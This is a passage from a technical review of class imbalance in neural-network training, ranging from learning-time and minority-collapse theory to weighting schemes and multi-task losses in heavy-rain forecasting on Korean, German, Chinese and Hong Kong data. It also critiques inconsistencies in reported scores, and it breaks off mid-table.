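The explanation uses a much simpler model. It replaces everything below the network's last layer with a list of numbers that training adjusts directly for each training image, and it uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. In this model, the pattern of the labels alone produces the staged learning.

In the model, a network learns a set of distinctions, each with a strength called a singular value. For the MNIST labels, each class gets a score that is positive on one side of the distinction, negative on the other and zero if the class is not involved, scaled so that the squared class scores add up to 1. The singular value is the square root of the sum of the squared scores of all images. For one common digit against the other, 200 images contribute 1/2 each, giving √100 = 10. For one rare digit against the other, 20 images contribute 1/2 each,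 giving √10, or about 3.2. For common against rare, all 220 images contribute 1/4 each, giving √55, or about 7.4.

Let *a* be how much of a distinction the network has learned so far and σ its singular value. Under gradient descent,

da/dt = 2a(σ − a).

The factor *a* appears because the network's output is a product of two layers, and each layer learns slowly while the other is small. This factor starts close to zero, grows like e^(2σt) and levels off at σ, so the time needed is inversely proportional to σ. The network therefore takes longer to learn to distinguish the two rare classes than the common ones, by a factor of the square root of the imbalance ratio, here √10 or about 3.2.

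A class weight λ multiplies the rate, which changes the learning time to 1/(λσ). Since σ grows with the square root of the class size, a weight inversely proportional to that square root cancels the growth. The table gives the resulting times for the MNIST proportions, with the time for the fastest distinction in each column set to 1. The last column uses the same formula with full inverse-frequency weights.

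| Distinction | Singular value | No weights | Inverse-square-root weights | Inverse-frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common against common | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Common against rare | 7.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Rare against rare | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With inverse-square-root weights, the network takes at most about 1.41 times as long to learn the slowest distinction as the fastest, however severe the imbalance. Full inverse-frequency weights overcorrect in this model, so the network would learn the rare digits first and the common ones last.

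The model predicts the correct order for the unweighted network, but its timing is only roughly right. The measured times were in the ratio 1 to 3.8 to 4.6, and the predicted ratio was 1 to 1.3 to 3.2. The weighted MNIST network, which used inverse-frequency weights, progressed fairly evenly across the classes, whereas the model predicts a reversed order. The model leaves out Adam and cross-entropy, which may explain this mismatch. The case for inverse-square-root weights therefore rests on the simplified model and on earlier studies, cited by Zhao and Thrampoulidis, in which the square root worked well in practice.

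### When rare classes merge

Some networks trained on imbalanced data never learn to tell the rare classes apart, however long they train. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted this from theory in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* and then found it in real networks.

The last layer of a classification network holds a list of numbers for each class, called its output vector. The network scores a class by combining this vector with its internal representation of the input, so two classes with the same vector always get the same score. Fang and colleagues analysed a model that keeps the last layer, lets every sample's representation vary freely, and caps the average size of both as a stand-in for weight decay. With balanced classes, the output vectors end up at equal angles, as far apart as possible. As some classes become rarer, their vectors move closer together, and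 beyond a finite imbalance ratio they are identical. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse.

The cap limits how far apart the class vectors can be. Separating two rare classes reduces the total loss only slightly, so training uses the limited separation for the common classes. With stronger weight decay, the rare vectors merge at a lower ratio of common to rare images per class. In one network trained on seven common and three rare classes of CIFAR-10 images, the rare vectors had merged at 5,000 to 1, when each rare class had a single training image.

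Another experiment kept the rare classes at five or six images each and added images of the common classes. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, accuracy on the rare classes was lower than with equal class sizes, and in some cases below 10 percent. Adding data on common cases can thus reduce accuracy on rare ones even when the number of rare samples stays the same.

The benefit of oversampling varied widely. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, with common classes 1,000 times larger than rare ones, it raised one network's accuracy on five rare classes from 20.3 to 57.2 percent. Another network's accuracy on three rare classes rose only from 5.5 to 8.1 percent. Fang and colleagues reported the best of four oversampling rates, chosen by test accuracy, which slightly overstates the gains. The highest rate, which would have made all classes the same size, was never the best.

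That result is a reason to be cautious about a theorem that seems to favour full balancing. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if all the vectors have a fixed length, inverse-frequency weights restore the equal angles at the minimum of the loss, however unbalanced the data. The theorem concerns the end of training, while the square-root rule concerns how evenly the classes progress during training. In the model of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, nothing limits the size of the vectors, so weighted and unweighted networks both end up fitting every label exactly, and the weights lose their effect after long training. Evenly spaced classes on the training images also don't guarantee good results on new ones.

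### How long the rare class takes to catch up

An unweighted network can appear fully trained well before it has learned the rare group. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *When majority rules, minority loses*. If the rare group contributes little to the total loss, each solution that fits all the data has a close neighbour that fits only the majority. Training first moves towards the region around both solutions, where the gradients are so small that the remaining progress is slow.

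One experiment measured the distance between the majority-only solution and the full solution, using an image network and data in which about 3 percent of the samples belonged to the rare group. The network was trained first on the majority alone, then on all the data. It needed 469 more epochs on average to reach the full solution, although its parameters changed by only about 0.6 percent of their overall size.

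In a more typical run, Bachoc and colleagues cut one CIFAR-10 class from 5,000 images to 50 and recorded when training accuracy reached 90 percent, first overall and then on the rare class. ResNet-18, a standard network, needed 292 percent more epochs for the rare class, or almost four times as many. The increase ranged from 145 percent for the largest network to 450 percent for the smallest. It was 416 percent on census data with a rare group of high-income women, and 45 percent on satellite images. Training with Adam and weight decay produced a similar delay, as did XGBoost, which builds decision trees instead of a neural network.

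Bachoc and colleagues therefore recommend larger networks and longer training, and they warn that early stopping (ending training when held-out performance is best) can leave the rare group unlearned. Zhao and Thrampoulidis instead favour combining weighting with early stopping. The two recommendations are compatible, because weighting makes the network learn the rare class before early stopping ends training. The accuracy figures overstate the benefit of longer training without weights, because they were measured on the training data, where memorising a sample counts as learning it.

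### From pictures to weather

None of these experiments trained a weather forecaster. But the derivation of 1 + C cos α > 0 doesn't depend on images, so it applies to any network that learns a common and a rare class by gradient descent, including one that forecasts heavy rain. Recording the loss on heavy rain separately during training would be an easy way to check whether rain networks go through the same drop.

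Even so, the drop probably does not fully explain the Korean results. A network still in that phase gives heavy rain a low probability everywhere, whereas MetNet and ConvLSTM gave it high probabilities in the wrong places. Their errors are closer to those of the later stage that Mustapha and colleagues describe, when a network has fitted its few rare samples in a way that fails on new cases.

Faster learning also doesn't solve the problem of the warning threshold, because rain is too uncertain for even a well-trained network to give it probabilities close to 1. That threshold depends directly on the weighting rule. For a yes-or-no forecast at KoMet's heavy-rain frequency, the inverse-frequency weight of 83 would make an ideally trained network warn whenever the chance of heavy rain is above 1.2 percent. The inverse-square-root weight of about 9 would raise the threshold to about 10 percent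 and produce far fewer false alarms.

Recall on a balanced test set does not show how many false alarms a network would produce when one class is rare. A network that recognises 94 percent of both classes, about the best average in the animal and vehicle experiment, would have 112 hits, 7 misses and 593 false alarms among 10,000 KoMet points, for a CSI of 0.157. The selective forecaster in the earlier example has an average recall of only 74 percent but a slightly higher CSI, 0.167. An image method with better balanced recall can therefore do worse on the scores that forecasters use.

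The square-root law for learning times transfers less directly. For KoMet's three classes, the model of Zhao and Thrampoulidis learns two distinctions, roughly dry versus wet and ordinary versus heavy rain, and the second takes about 3.1 times as long as the first. That is much less than 8.6, the square root of the ratio of dry to heavy-rain points, because the ordinary-rain samples also help with the second distinction. A yes-or-no event has only one distinction, so the model predicts no delay, even though Francazi and colleagues observed a long one with two classes. The model probably misses that delay because it gives each sample its own free representation, which removes the conflict between classes in shared layers.

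Balanced batches are harder to make from weather maps than from photographs. One map contains thousands of points, nearly all without heavy rain, and the heavy-rain points usually belong to the same storm. Their gradients are probably very similar, so 40 points from one storm would reduce noise in the gradient's direction much less than photos of 40 different vehicles would. An equivalent method for weather maps would balance batches by storm rather than by point. Lee and colleagues came fairly close to this by adding altered copies of their rainier samples, but the copies contained no new storms.

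Minority collapse needs at least two rare classes, so it can't affect a network with one heavy-rain class and one common class. It could matter for forecasters who divide extreme rain into several bands. KoMet has about 73 dry points for each heavy-rain point, far below the 5,000 to 1 ratio at which the CIFAR-10 classes merged. But that threshold varies with weight decay and the number of rare classes, and a band above 30 mm would be much rarer than heavy rain as a whole.

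## Class weights and a second training task on Korean, German and Chinese rain

The image experiments suggest that class weights help a network learn a rare class sooner. Tang and colleagues tried weights on rain, together with a second training task and a small architecture change, then removed these additions to see what each contributed. Their benchmark, PostRainBench, includes a German dataset, a Chinese dataset and KoMet, on which their retrained baseline networks had heavy-rain CSI below 0.01.

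The German data cover an area in the west of the country from 2011 to 2018. The Chinese data come from a public competition and cover April to October of 2020 and 2021. In both cases a regional physics model supplies forecasts three hours ahead, and the network corrects them.

| | Korea | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input variables | 12 | 143 | 28 |
| Training samples | 4,920 | 15,189 | 2,264 |
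| Test samples | 2,542 | 2,671 | 760 |
| Heavy rain starts at | 10 mm/h | 2 mm/h | 2 mm/h |
| No rain | 87.24% | 85.10% | 91.75% |
| Ordinary rain | 11.57% | 13.80% | 3.81% |
| Heavy rain | 1.19% | 1.10% | 4.44% |
| Class weights | 1, 5, 30 | 1, 5, 30 | 1, 15, 10 |

"Heavy rain" is a loose label here, since 2 mm in an hour would count as ordinary rain in KoMet. In the Chinese data, heavy rain is slightly more common than ordinary rain, so it has the smaller weight. Only the Korean and German data have a heavy-rain class of about one percent.

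Tang and colleagues' weights are a compromise, with heavy rain weighted at 30. Heavy rain would need a weight of 73 in Korea and 77 in Germany to count as much in total as no rain, while the inverse-square-root rule from the image experiments would give it about 9 in both countries.

### One network, two outputs

Their model, CAMT (Channel Attention Enhanced Multi-Task Learning), starts from Swin-Unet, a transformer with the compress-then-expand shape of a U-Net. Swin-Unet divides the map into patches and combines information from each patch with information from the patches around it.

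Tang and colleagues first added channel attention, a small network that uses each input variable's average and maximum over the map to score it from 0 to 1. The scores let the main network rely more on some variables than on others. This should matter most in Germany, where many of the 143 variables are noisy or closely related.

Next they gave the network two output layers in place of one. The first outputs the probabilities of no rain, rain and heavy rain at each grid point, and the second outputs the amount of rain. Both use the same internal representation of the weather. Training on two outputs at once is called multi-task training, and the loss is a sum with one term for each task:

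L = Σ [ −w(c) ln q(c) + α (f − r)² ].

The sum runs over grid points. At each point, c is the class that occurred, w(c) is its class weight, and q(c) is the probability the network gave it. The forecast amount is f and the observed amount is r. α sets the importance of the second task, and Tang and colleagues used 100 on all three datasets.

The second task's influence on training depends on the unit of the rain amounts as well as on α. If the network gives heavy rain a probability of 0.08 at a point where it fell, that point adds 30 × 2.53, or about 76, to the first term. With amounts in millimetres, forecasting 2 mm where 12 mm fell would add 100 × 10², or 10,000, to the second term. The squared error would then leave the class labels little influence on the shared layers.

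### What a second task could add

Rain amounts contain information that the class labels omit, such as the difference between 0.2 mm and 9.8 mm in an hour. A network that also forecasts amounts learns from every rainy hour which weather brings more rain. Rainy hours far outnumber heavy-rain hours, so the second task could partly make up for the shortage of heavy-rain examples.

Squared error also gives heavy rain more influence. The slope of (f − r)² with respect to the forecast is 2(f − r). If the network forecasts almost no rain, an hour with 20 mm sends a gradient 20 times as large to the shared layers as an hour with 1 mm, even without class weights.

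But a second task does not lower the warning threshold. Each task has its own output layer and loss, so a network flexible enough to minimise both losses would output the same class probabilities with or without the task of predicting rain amounts. An unweighted network that never gives heavy rain the highest probability would still never forecast it. The second task can help only by improving the shared representation, for example when the network has learned too little about heavy rain or has memorised the few cases in its training data.

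*A step towards understanding why classification helps regression* (2023) studies the opposite arrangement, in which the network mainly predicts a quantity and the classification loss is added to that task. In tests on simple one-dimensional functions, the added loss helped most when some values were much rarer than others. It also helped on imbalanced image datasets and on predicting how far a video had progressed. These results support the general idea, but they concern errors in the predicted quantity, not warnings for a rare event.

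Some systems use separate networks to detect rain and to estimate how much fell. *Oya* (2025) describes a method of estimating rainfall worldwide with two U-Nets, one for each task. Dry observations outnumber wet ones 18 to 1, so the amount network trains only on the wet ones, which avoids that imbalance. The detection network still trains on the imbalanced data and needs its own remedies. Separate networks also can't share learned features, which is the main attraction of multi-task training.

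### Removing the parts one by one

Tang and colleagues ran their ablation, an experiment that removes or adds components, on the German data. It covers all eight combinations of class weights, second task and channel attention. The question marks in the table flag scores that contradict each other.

| Added to Swin-Unet | Rain CSI | Rain HSS | Heavy-rain CSI | Heavy-rain HSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
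| Nothing | 0.521 | 0.628 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Second task | 0.516 | 0.629 | 0.067 (?) | 0.007 (?) |
| Channel attention | 0.513 | 0.624 | 0.115 | 0.204 |
| Second task, channel attention | 0.517 | 0.625 | 0.042 (?) | 0.008 (?) |
| Class weights | 0.490 | 0.580 | 0.188 | 0.307 |
| Class weights, second task | 0.505 | 0.602 | 0.183 | 0.305 |
| Class weights, channel attention | 0.495 | 0.588 | 0.192 | 0.317 |
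| All three | 0.514 | 0.609 | 0.209 | 0.339 |

On the German set, the plain network has the best rain CSI of the eight but a heavy-rain CSI of zero. This collapse is as clear as any in the Korean data, even though the German set has three times as many training samples and a much lower threshold for heavy rain.

Class weights alone raise heavy-rain CSI from 0.000 to 0.188, which is 90 percent of the full model's score. All four weighted networks score between 0.183 and 0.209, while no unweighted network scores above 0.115. Weighting also lowers rain CSI from 0.521 to 0.490.

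The formula for class weights explains that drawback. With weights of 1 for no rain and 5 for rain, an ideally trained network forecasts rain over no rain when the chance of rain exceeds one in six, rather than one in two. Its threshold for heavy rain is between 3 and 14 percent, depending on how the remaining probability divides between rain and no rain. Lowering both thresholds produces many more warnings, and the extra ones are less reliable.

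Channel attention alone scores 0.115, a little over half of the full model's score, and lowers rain CSI by only 0.008. It doesn't change the warning threshold, so the gain must come from higher probabilities for heavy rain in the right places. This suggests that the plain network's collapse was partly a failure to learn. The loss on held-out data also supports this. It rose during training for the plain network, which is usually a sign of overfitting, but fell for the network with channel attention and class weights.

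The second task mainly repairs the damage that the weights do to ordinary rain. Adding it raises rain CSI from 0.490 to 0.505 in a weighted network, and from 0.495 to 0.514 in a network with weights and channel attention. Tang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.003 for the full model's rain CSI over three runs, so these gains are probably real. Heavy-rain CSI changes by −0.005 in the first comparison and +0.017 in the second, but its standard deviation for the full model is 0.014, so neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance.

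One possible explanation is that the squared error has no class weights, so dry and lightly rainy points still influence the shared layers in proportion to their number. This may counteract the weighted loss's tendency to make the model forecast rain too often.

Another project reached a similar result with weights and no second task. In *A Space-Time Transformer for Precipitation Nowcasting*, Harris and Chen (2025) forecast the rain total over the next four hours from satellite images. They divided the possible totals into 64 classes and weighted each class by its inverse frequency. They then measured how often the true class was among the network's three most likely, averaged so that every class counted equally. Weighting raised this score from 0.076, barely above the 0.047 expected from three random picks, to 0.272. Without weights, the network drifted toward forecasting little or no rain.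 The score hides most of the harm from weighting, though, because "no rain" is only one of 64 classes and mistakes on it hardly lower the average. The weighted model won its category of the Weather4Cast 2025 competition.

### Two rows that cannot be right

For a rare event, HSS is close to 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI). The unweighted network with the second task has a heavy-rain CSI of 0.067, which implies an HSS of about 0.13, but the printed value is 0.007. With channel attention added, the CSI of 0.042 implies an HSS of about 0.08, but the printed value is 0.008. The five other rows with a nonzero heavy-rain score fit the rule to within 0.01.

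Unusual patterns of hits and false alarms can't explain the mismatch. With an event frequency of 1.1 percent, a forecaster whose HSS is 0.007 or 0.008 can have a CSI of no more than about 0.015, and can reach that only by forecasting heavy rain over most of the map.

The percentages in the same table help with one of the rows. The table lists the CSI of 0.042 as a 97.6 percent fall from the full model, but going from 0.209 to 0.042 is a fall of 80 percent. The HSS does fall by 97.6 percent, from 0.339 to 0.008. The HSS is therefore probably correct, and the true CSI is probably about 0.004, which a misplaced decimal point would turn into 0.042. In the other row, moving the decimal point in 0.067 still leaves a CSI about twice as high as the HSS allows, and swapping the two columns gives a CSI about five times too low for its HSS, so neither error explains that row.

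Tang and colleagues presented a shorter version of the paper at a workshop of ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. It contains the same figures in both rows, so it doesn't settle the matter.

The second task's effect without weights is therefore uncertain, but it was small at best. If the HSS values are right, it was close to zero, as expected from the argument about thresholds. Combining the second task with channel attention gave a heavy-rain score of 0.042 or 0.004, depending on the reading, against 0.115 for channel attention alone. Predicting rain amounts may have dominated the training of the shared layers, or the difference may reflect the wide variation in unweighted networks' heavy-rain scores from run to run. The unweighted U-Net had a German heavy-rain CSI of 0.082 with a standard deviation of 0.028, so the 0.115 for channel attention is also somewhat uncertain.

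### How large the gains are

Tang and colleagues report that, on all three datasets, the full model beats the physics model and every network they compared it with. They trained the three KoMet designs and FourCastNet, which NVIDIA researchers designed for global weather forecasting. The table gives mean CSI over three runs. The row for the KoMet designs shows the best of the three for each score.

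| Forecaster | Korea, rain | Korea, heavy | Germany, rain | Germany, heavy | China, rain | China, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics model | 0.263 | 0.045 | 0.338 | 0.178 | 0.164 | 0.110 |
| Best of U-Net, ConvLSTM, MetNet | 0.302 | 0.009 | 0.491 | 0.091 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| FourCastNet | 0.314 | 0.011 | 0.494 | 0.157 | 0.163 | 0.114 |
| CAMT | 0.321 ± 0.005 | 0.052 ± 0.010 | 0.514 ± 0.003 | 0.209 ± 0.014 | 0.208 ± 0.007 | 0.145 ± 0.015 |

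#### Korea

Tang and colleagues describe CAMT as the first deep learning model to outperform a physics model on heavy rain, with a 15.6 percent higher CSI in Korea. The absolute difference is 0.007, less than the standard deviation between runs.

The detailed scores, which seem to come from a single run, look worse. For every 1,000 hours of heavy rain, CAMT forecast heavy rain 729 times and was right 67 times, while the physics model forecast it 266 times and was right 55 times. CAMT had 12 more hits but about 450 more false alarms, and its FAR was 0.908 against 0.795. These counts give CAMT a CSI of 67/(1,000 + 729 − 67), or 0.040, although the table lists 0.048. The network was probably slightly worse than the physics model in that run.

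The margin was just as small in the test by Lee, An and colleagues, at 0.063 against 0.060. The network clearly avoided the collapse seen in the unweighted designs in Korea, but the evidence that it beats the physics model there is weak.

#### Germany

The lead over the physics model on the German data, 0.209 against 0.178, is more convincing because it is about twice the standard deviation.

| German data | Forecaster | POD | FAR | Frequency bias | CSI |
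|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Physics model | 0.925 | 0.652 | 2.657 | 0.338 |
| | U-Net | 0.631 | 0.305 | 0.908 | 0.495 |
| | CAMT | 0.811 | 0.418 | 1.393 | 0.513 |
| Heavy rain | Physics model | 0.434 | 0.767 | 1.863 | 0.178 |
| | U-Net | 0.053 | 0.412 | 0.090 | 0.051 |
| | CAMT | 0.280 | 0.557 | 0.632 | 0.207 |

The physics model forecast heavy rain nearly twice as often as it occurred, while U-Net forecast it less than a tenth as often as it occurred. CAMT falls between them. For every 1,000 heavy-rain events, CAMT had 280 hits and 352 false alarms, while the physics model had 434 hits and 1,429 false alarms. Someone for whom missing heavy rain is much worse than a false alarm might still prefer the physics model, despite its lower CSI.

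For ordinary rain, CAMT's CSI is only slightly higher than U-Net's, but CAMT forecasts rain much more often. Frequency bias rose from 0.908 to 1.393, and FAR from 0.305 to 0.418. Per 1,000 rain events, CAMT had 180 more hits than U-Net and about 305 more false alarms. By the rule from the first section, extra forecasts raise CSI if their ratio of hits to false alarms is higher than the current CSI. Here the ratio is 0.59 and U-Net's CSI is 0.495, so CSI rose slightly. A user who minds false alarms more than misses would prefer U-Net.

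Anyone recalculating these scores should use the standard definitions of POD and FAR, not the formulas in the paper's appendix. Tang and colleagues give POD there as a/(a + b), which is the share of forecasts that were right, and FAR as c/(a + c), which is the share of events missed. The reported scores follow the standard definitions, under which frequency bias equals POD/(1 − FAR). For U-Net's German rain forecasts, 0.631/0.695 is 0.908, which matches the bias in the table.

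The reported gains in HSS are less reliable than those in CSI. For German heavy rain, Tang and colleagues report an HSS of 0.173 for the physics model and 0.339 for CAMT, an improvement of 96 percent. But the physics model's POD and frequency bias imply an HSS of about 0.29, which would make the improvement about 16 percent, in line with the 17.4 percent gain in CSI. The physics model's HSS values for China are also too low to be consistent with the other scores in their rows.

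#### China

The relative gains are largest in China, at 31.8 percent over the physics model for heavy rain and 26.8 percent for rain, but the test there was also the easiest to do well on by memorising the training data. Tang and colleagues split the Chinese data at random into training, validation and test sets in a 6:2:2 ratio. The 3,776 maps cover 428 days, or nearly nine a day, and the weather often changes little from one map to the next. With a random split, about 84 percent of test maps have a training map immediately before or after them.

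A network can therefore score well by recognising a storm it has already seen. The physics model can't, so the comparison unfairly favours the networks. U-Net, ConvLSTM and MetNet had the same advantage and still did worse than the physics model, so the overlap can't fully explain CAMT's lead. But a network that fits its training data better also gains more from the overlap. Splitting the data by year or month would show how much of the lead remains without it.

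### Weights on other networks

The ablation tests each addition only on Swin-Unet. Tang and colleagues also tried their framework with U-Net, ConvLSTM and MetNet, but they report "limited improvements" and give no figures. They concluded that imbalanced rain forecasting needs a stronger network as well as their framework.

They also replaced Swin-Unet with ViT, a simpler transformer that divides the map into patches without the U-Net shape, and kept all three additions. In Korea, ViT's rain CSI was slightly higher than Swin-Unet's (0.326 against 0.321), and its heavy-rain score was slightly lower. In China, its heavy-rain CSI was 0.068, well below the physics model's 0.110.

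For Germany, the paper reports a mean heavy-rain CSI of 0.194 for ViT and concludes that ViT beat the physics model. That mean is probably also wrong, because it is higher than the CSI of the best of the three runs, 0.041. The mean HSS of 0.050 corresponds to a CSI of about 0.026, which is consistent with the best run. If so, ViT nearly collapsed on German heavy rain even with a second task, channel attention and class weights, which can't help much if a network's probabilities are poor.

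### Rain over the Amazon

Research on deforestation also supports the second task. *Interpretable rainfall modelling reveals rapid reorganisation of Amazonian rainfall under vegetation loss* (Horvath-Makkos and Minhas, 2026) uses a network that forecasts rain one hour ahead, and changes the vegetation in its input to see how the rain responds. The network is a ConvLSTM trained on ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past weather. It outputs the probability that a grid cell stays dry, meaning under 0.1 mm, and the amount of rain. The loss is the plain average of a cross-entropy and a squared error.

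The network also uses the first output to correct the second. If the chance of a dry hour is above 60 percent and the forecast amount is below 0.1 mm, it sets the forecast to zero. This removes the faint drizzle that networks trained on squared error tend to spread over dry areas.

Horvath-Makkos and Minhas report that they tried other remedies for imbalance and that joint training on occurrence and amount worked best, particularly for very light and very heavy rain. They give no scores for the alternatives, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. They do compare the two-output network with a similar one that forecasts only amounts.

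| Score | Amounts only | Occurrence and amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.839 | 0.841 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.669 | 0.687 |
| Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency | 0.704 | 0.689 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0413 | 0.0448 |

The second task slightly improved both rank correlations, which measure whether the network puts wetter and drier hours in the right order. It slightly worsened the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares the squared error with that of always forecasting the average and equals 1 for a perfect forecast. The squared error rose by 8 percent. This tradeoff is common, since a network with a second objective no longer uses all its capacity for the first.

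The study provides little evidence about rare classes. About 44 percent of the values in the dataset are dry, so the dry and wet classes are nearly balanced, and the second task doesn't single out heavy rain. The two-output network's CSI was 0.30 at 8 mm per hour and 0.39 at 20 mm per hour, which is high for such amounts, but there is no matching score for the network without the second task. The two-output network's input also includes the previous hour's rain, and heavy rain often continues for another hour. Scores from such short forecasts aren't comparable with those from Korean forecasts made up to three and a half days ahead.

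The paper is also unclear about which loss the final network used. The main text describes an ordinary squared error, but according to a supplementary note, a balanced version that gives rare amounts more weight worked best for light rain and became the final choice. If the note is correct, the preferred method combined a second task with loss reweighting.

### Recent tests that change several things at once

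Two studies from 2026 also added a second task and had large gains on heavy rain, but neither isolates its effect.

Hong, Wang and Abdulah (2026), in *Event-Aware Spatiotemporal Precipitation Forecasting with Geographic Context and Physics-Guided Regularization*, forecast the amount of rain up to four hours ahead over part of eastern China. They added three things at once to a network with an ordinary loss: larger weights for errors at higher rain rates, a loss based on a smoothed CSI at 1, 4 and 8 mm per hour, and a second output that predicts whether any rain falls.

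| Score | Ordinary loss | All three additions |
|---|---|---|
| CSI at 1 mm/h | 0.323 | 0.339 |
| CSI at 8 mm/h | 0.046 | 0.101 |
| FAR at 8 mm/h | 0.424 | 0.540 |
| Mean absolute error (mm/h) | 0.229 | 0.256 |

CSI at the highest threshold more than doubled, but false alarms increased and the average error grew by 12 percent. The network also went from slightly underestimating rain on average to overestimating it by the same amount. The second output probably contributed little to the gain at 8 mm, because it only separates rain from no rain at 0.1 mm, while the other two additions target heavy rain directly. Hong and colleagues used a single random seed, so the size of the gain is also uncertain.

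The main task of *MAGPIE-Net* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is event warning, and forecasting rainfall amounts is an extra task. The network uses satellite images to warn up to three hours ahead of heavy rain near weather stations in central and eastern China. Its main event is at least 20 mm in an hour anywhere within 40 km of a station, and five more outputs cover smaller areas or a threshold of 50 mm. During training the network also forecasts a rain map and the amount at each station, on the grounds that a yes-or-no label doesn't record how hard it rained or how the storm was organised. The event losses give positive cases a weight of only 2, but Lin and colleagues also discarded 90 percent of the training samples without any event.

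Averaged over the six event definitions, CSI was 0.143 for the full network and 0.015 for a network with the same core trained only on rain maps. The full network also has input features that mark rapidly growing clouds, and a learned method for converting map values into station forecasts. Replacing the learned conversion with simple interpolation lowered CSI only to 0.133, so the conversion accounts for little of the gain. Training without the cloud features reduced the share of heavy-rain episodes detected from 65.1 to 57.1 percent, which is also modest compared with the ninefold difference in CSI.

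Most of the gain therefore comes from forecasting the event directly, but part of that may be due to the warning threshold. Lin and colleagues chose a probability threshold for each event output by maximising CSI on the 2022 season, and tested on 2023. A forecast from a rain map counted as a warning only if the mapped amount reached 20 or 50 mm. Squared error favours smooth maps with few extreme values, so a lower cut-off for the maps, chosen on the same 2022 data, would probably have narrowed the gap. Lin and colleagues also didn't train a version with the event losses and no rain amounts, so it is unclear whether the amounts helped the warnings.

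## Radar rainfall over Hong Kong and the United States: weighting errors by intensity

Many rain networks forecast an amount in millimetres per hour, so they have no class probabilities to reweight. Researchers instead multiply the error at each point by a weight that depends on how hard it rained there, similar to class weighting. Most of these networks train on squared error, which penalizes failures on rare heavy rain too little. *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* (2025) calls its use "near-ubiquitous" in data-driven rain forecasting.

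### Why squared error misses extremes

Suppose that radar images like the current one lead to 20 mm/h at some place 10 percent of the time and to 1 mm/h the other 90 percent. If a network forecasts *f*, its average squared error there is

0.1 (20 − f)² + 0.9 (1 − f)².

The minimum is at f = 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 mm/h, the mean of the outcomes. The mean minimizes squared error for any set of outcomes, because the average squared error equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance between the forecast and their mean. Training can't change the variance, so it pulls the forecast toward the conditional mean, which is the average outcome for a given input.

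If the warning line is 10 mm/h, a forecast of 2.9 mm/h gives no warning. The network would forecast more than 10 mm/h only if the chance of 20 mm/h were above 47 percent. Forecasting 20 mm/h instead of the conditional mean would raise the average squared error from 32.5 to 325. So a perfectly trained network can miss nearly all heavy rain, just as a classifier with perfect probabilities can miss nearly all cases of a rare class.

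Radar forecasts blur as the lead time grows and the position of each storm becomes less certain. Yan, Foo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fourier Amplitude and Correlation Loss* that a larger network doesn't help unless it reduces this uncertainty. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) shows the effect of averaging, using a model that generates sharp rain maps that differ from run to run. The plain average of 16 such maps did no better at heavy-rain thresholds than AlphaPre, an older network with blurred forecasts, because the peaks were in different places and averaging flattened them.

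Now give errors at 20 mm/h a weight of 10 and errors at 1 mm/h a weight of 1. The best forecast becomes the weighted mean:

f = (10 × 0.1 × 20 + 1 × 0.9 × 1) / (10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 20.9 / 1.9 = 11.0 mm/h.

This is above the warning line, which the network now crosses whenever the chance of 20 mm/h is above about 8 percent. As with class weights, the network behaves as if the chance were higher than it is, here 53 percent instead of 10. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for networks that forecast a whole probability distribution. If the true density of outcomes is g(y) and the weight is w(y), the weighted loss is lowest when the forecast density is proportional to w(y)g(y).

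The 11.0 mm/h forecast is also a poor estimate of the amount, since the rain will be either 1 or 20 mm/h. Its ordinary squared error is 98, three times that of the conditional mean, and nine out of ten of the resulting warnings are false alarms. Training on quantiles, as in *Beyond MSE* (2026), can also move a forecast away from the mean.

### Hong Kong: the balanced errors

*Deep Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known intensity weights. Nowcasting means forecasting a few hours ahead at most, usually from radar. The paper's dataset, HKO-7, contains Hong Kong Observatory radar images from 2009 to 2015, taken every six minutes over a 512 km by 512 km area centred on the city. A network receives five images and forecasts the next 20, which cover two hours.

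Only 0.42 percent of the pixels reach 30 mm/h, the level Shi and colleagues associate with a rainstorm warning. They weighted each pixel according to its observed rain rate. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Observed rain (mm/h) | Share of pixels | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 90.25% | 1 | 69.3% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 4.38% | 1 | 3.4% |
| 2 to 5 | 2.46% | 2 | 3.8% |
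| 5 to 10 | 1.35% | 5 | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 | 1.14% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 30 or more | 0.42% | 30 | 9.7% |

Pixels under 2 mm/h outnumber rainstorm pixels by 225 to 1, so equalising the two classes would require a weight of 225 on rainstorm pixels instead of 30.

Shi and colleagues put these weights into two losses, the balanced mean squared error (B-MSE) and the balanced mean absolute error (B-MAE):

B-MSE = (1/N) Σ w (x − x̂)²

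B-MAE = (1/N) Σ w |x − x̂|

Here x is the observed value of a pixel, x̂ the forecast value and w the weight. The sums run over all pixels of all N images, and pixels with radar noise have a weight of 0. Training minimised the sum of the two losses.

#### What the weights do on a radar scale

The example with 20 and 1 mm/h uses HKO-7's weights for those rates, but networks trained on HKO-7 probably don't predict 11.0 mm/h. Their images store radar reflectivity, the strength of the returned signal, which rises with the logarithm of the rain rate. The published losses are consistent with errors measured on these images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For the networks with balanced training, B-MSE is less than half of B-MAE, so most of the weighted error must come from differences below 1.

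A mean of logarithms corresponds to a much lower rain rate than a mean of rates. The best forecast under absolute error is the median. The table gives the best forecast under each loss for the same 10 percent chance of 20 mm/h.

| Loss | Equal weights | Weights of 10 and 1 |
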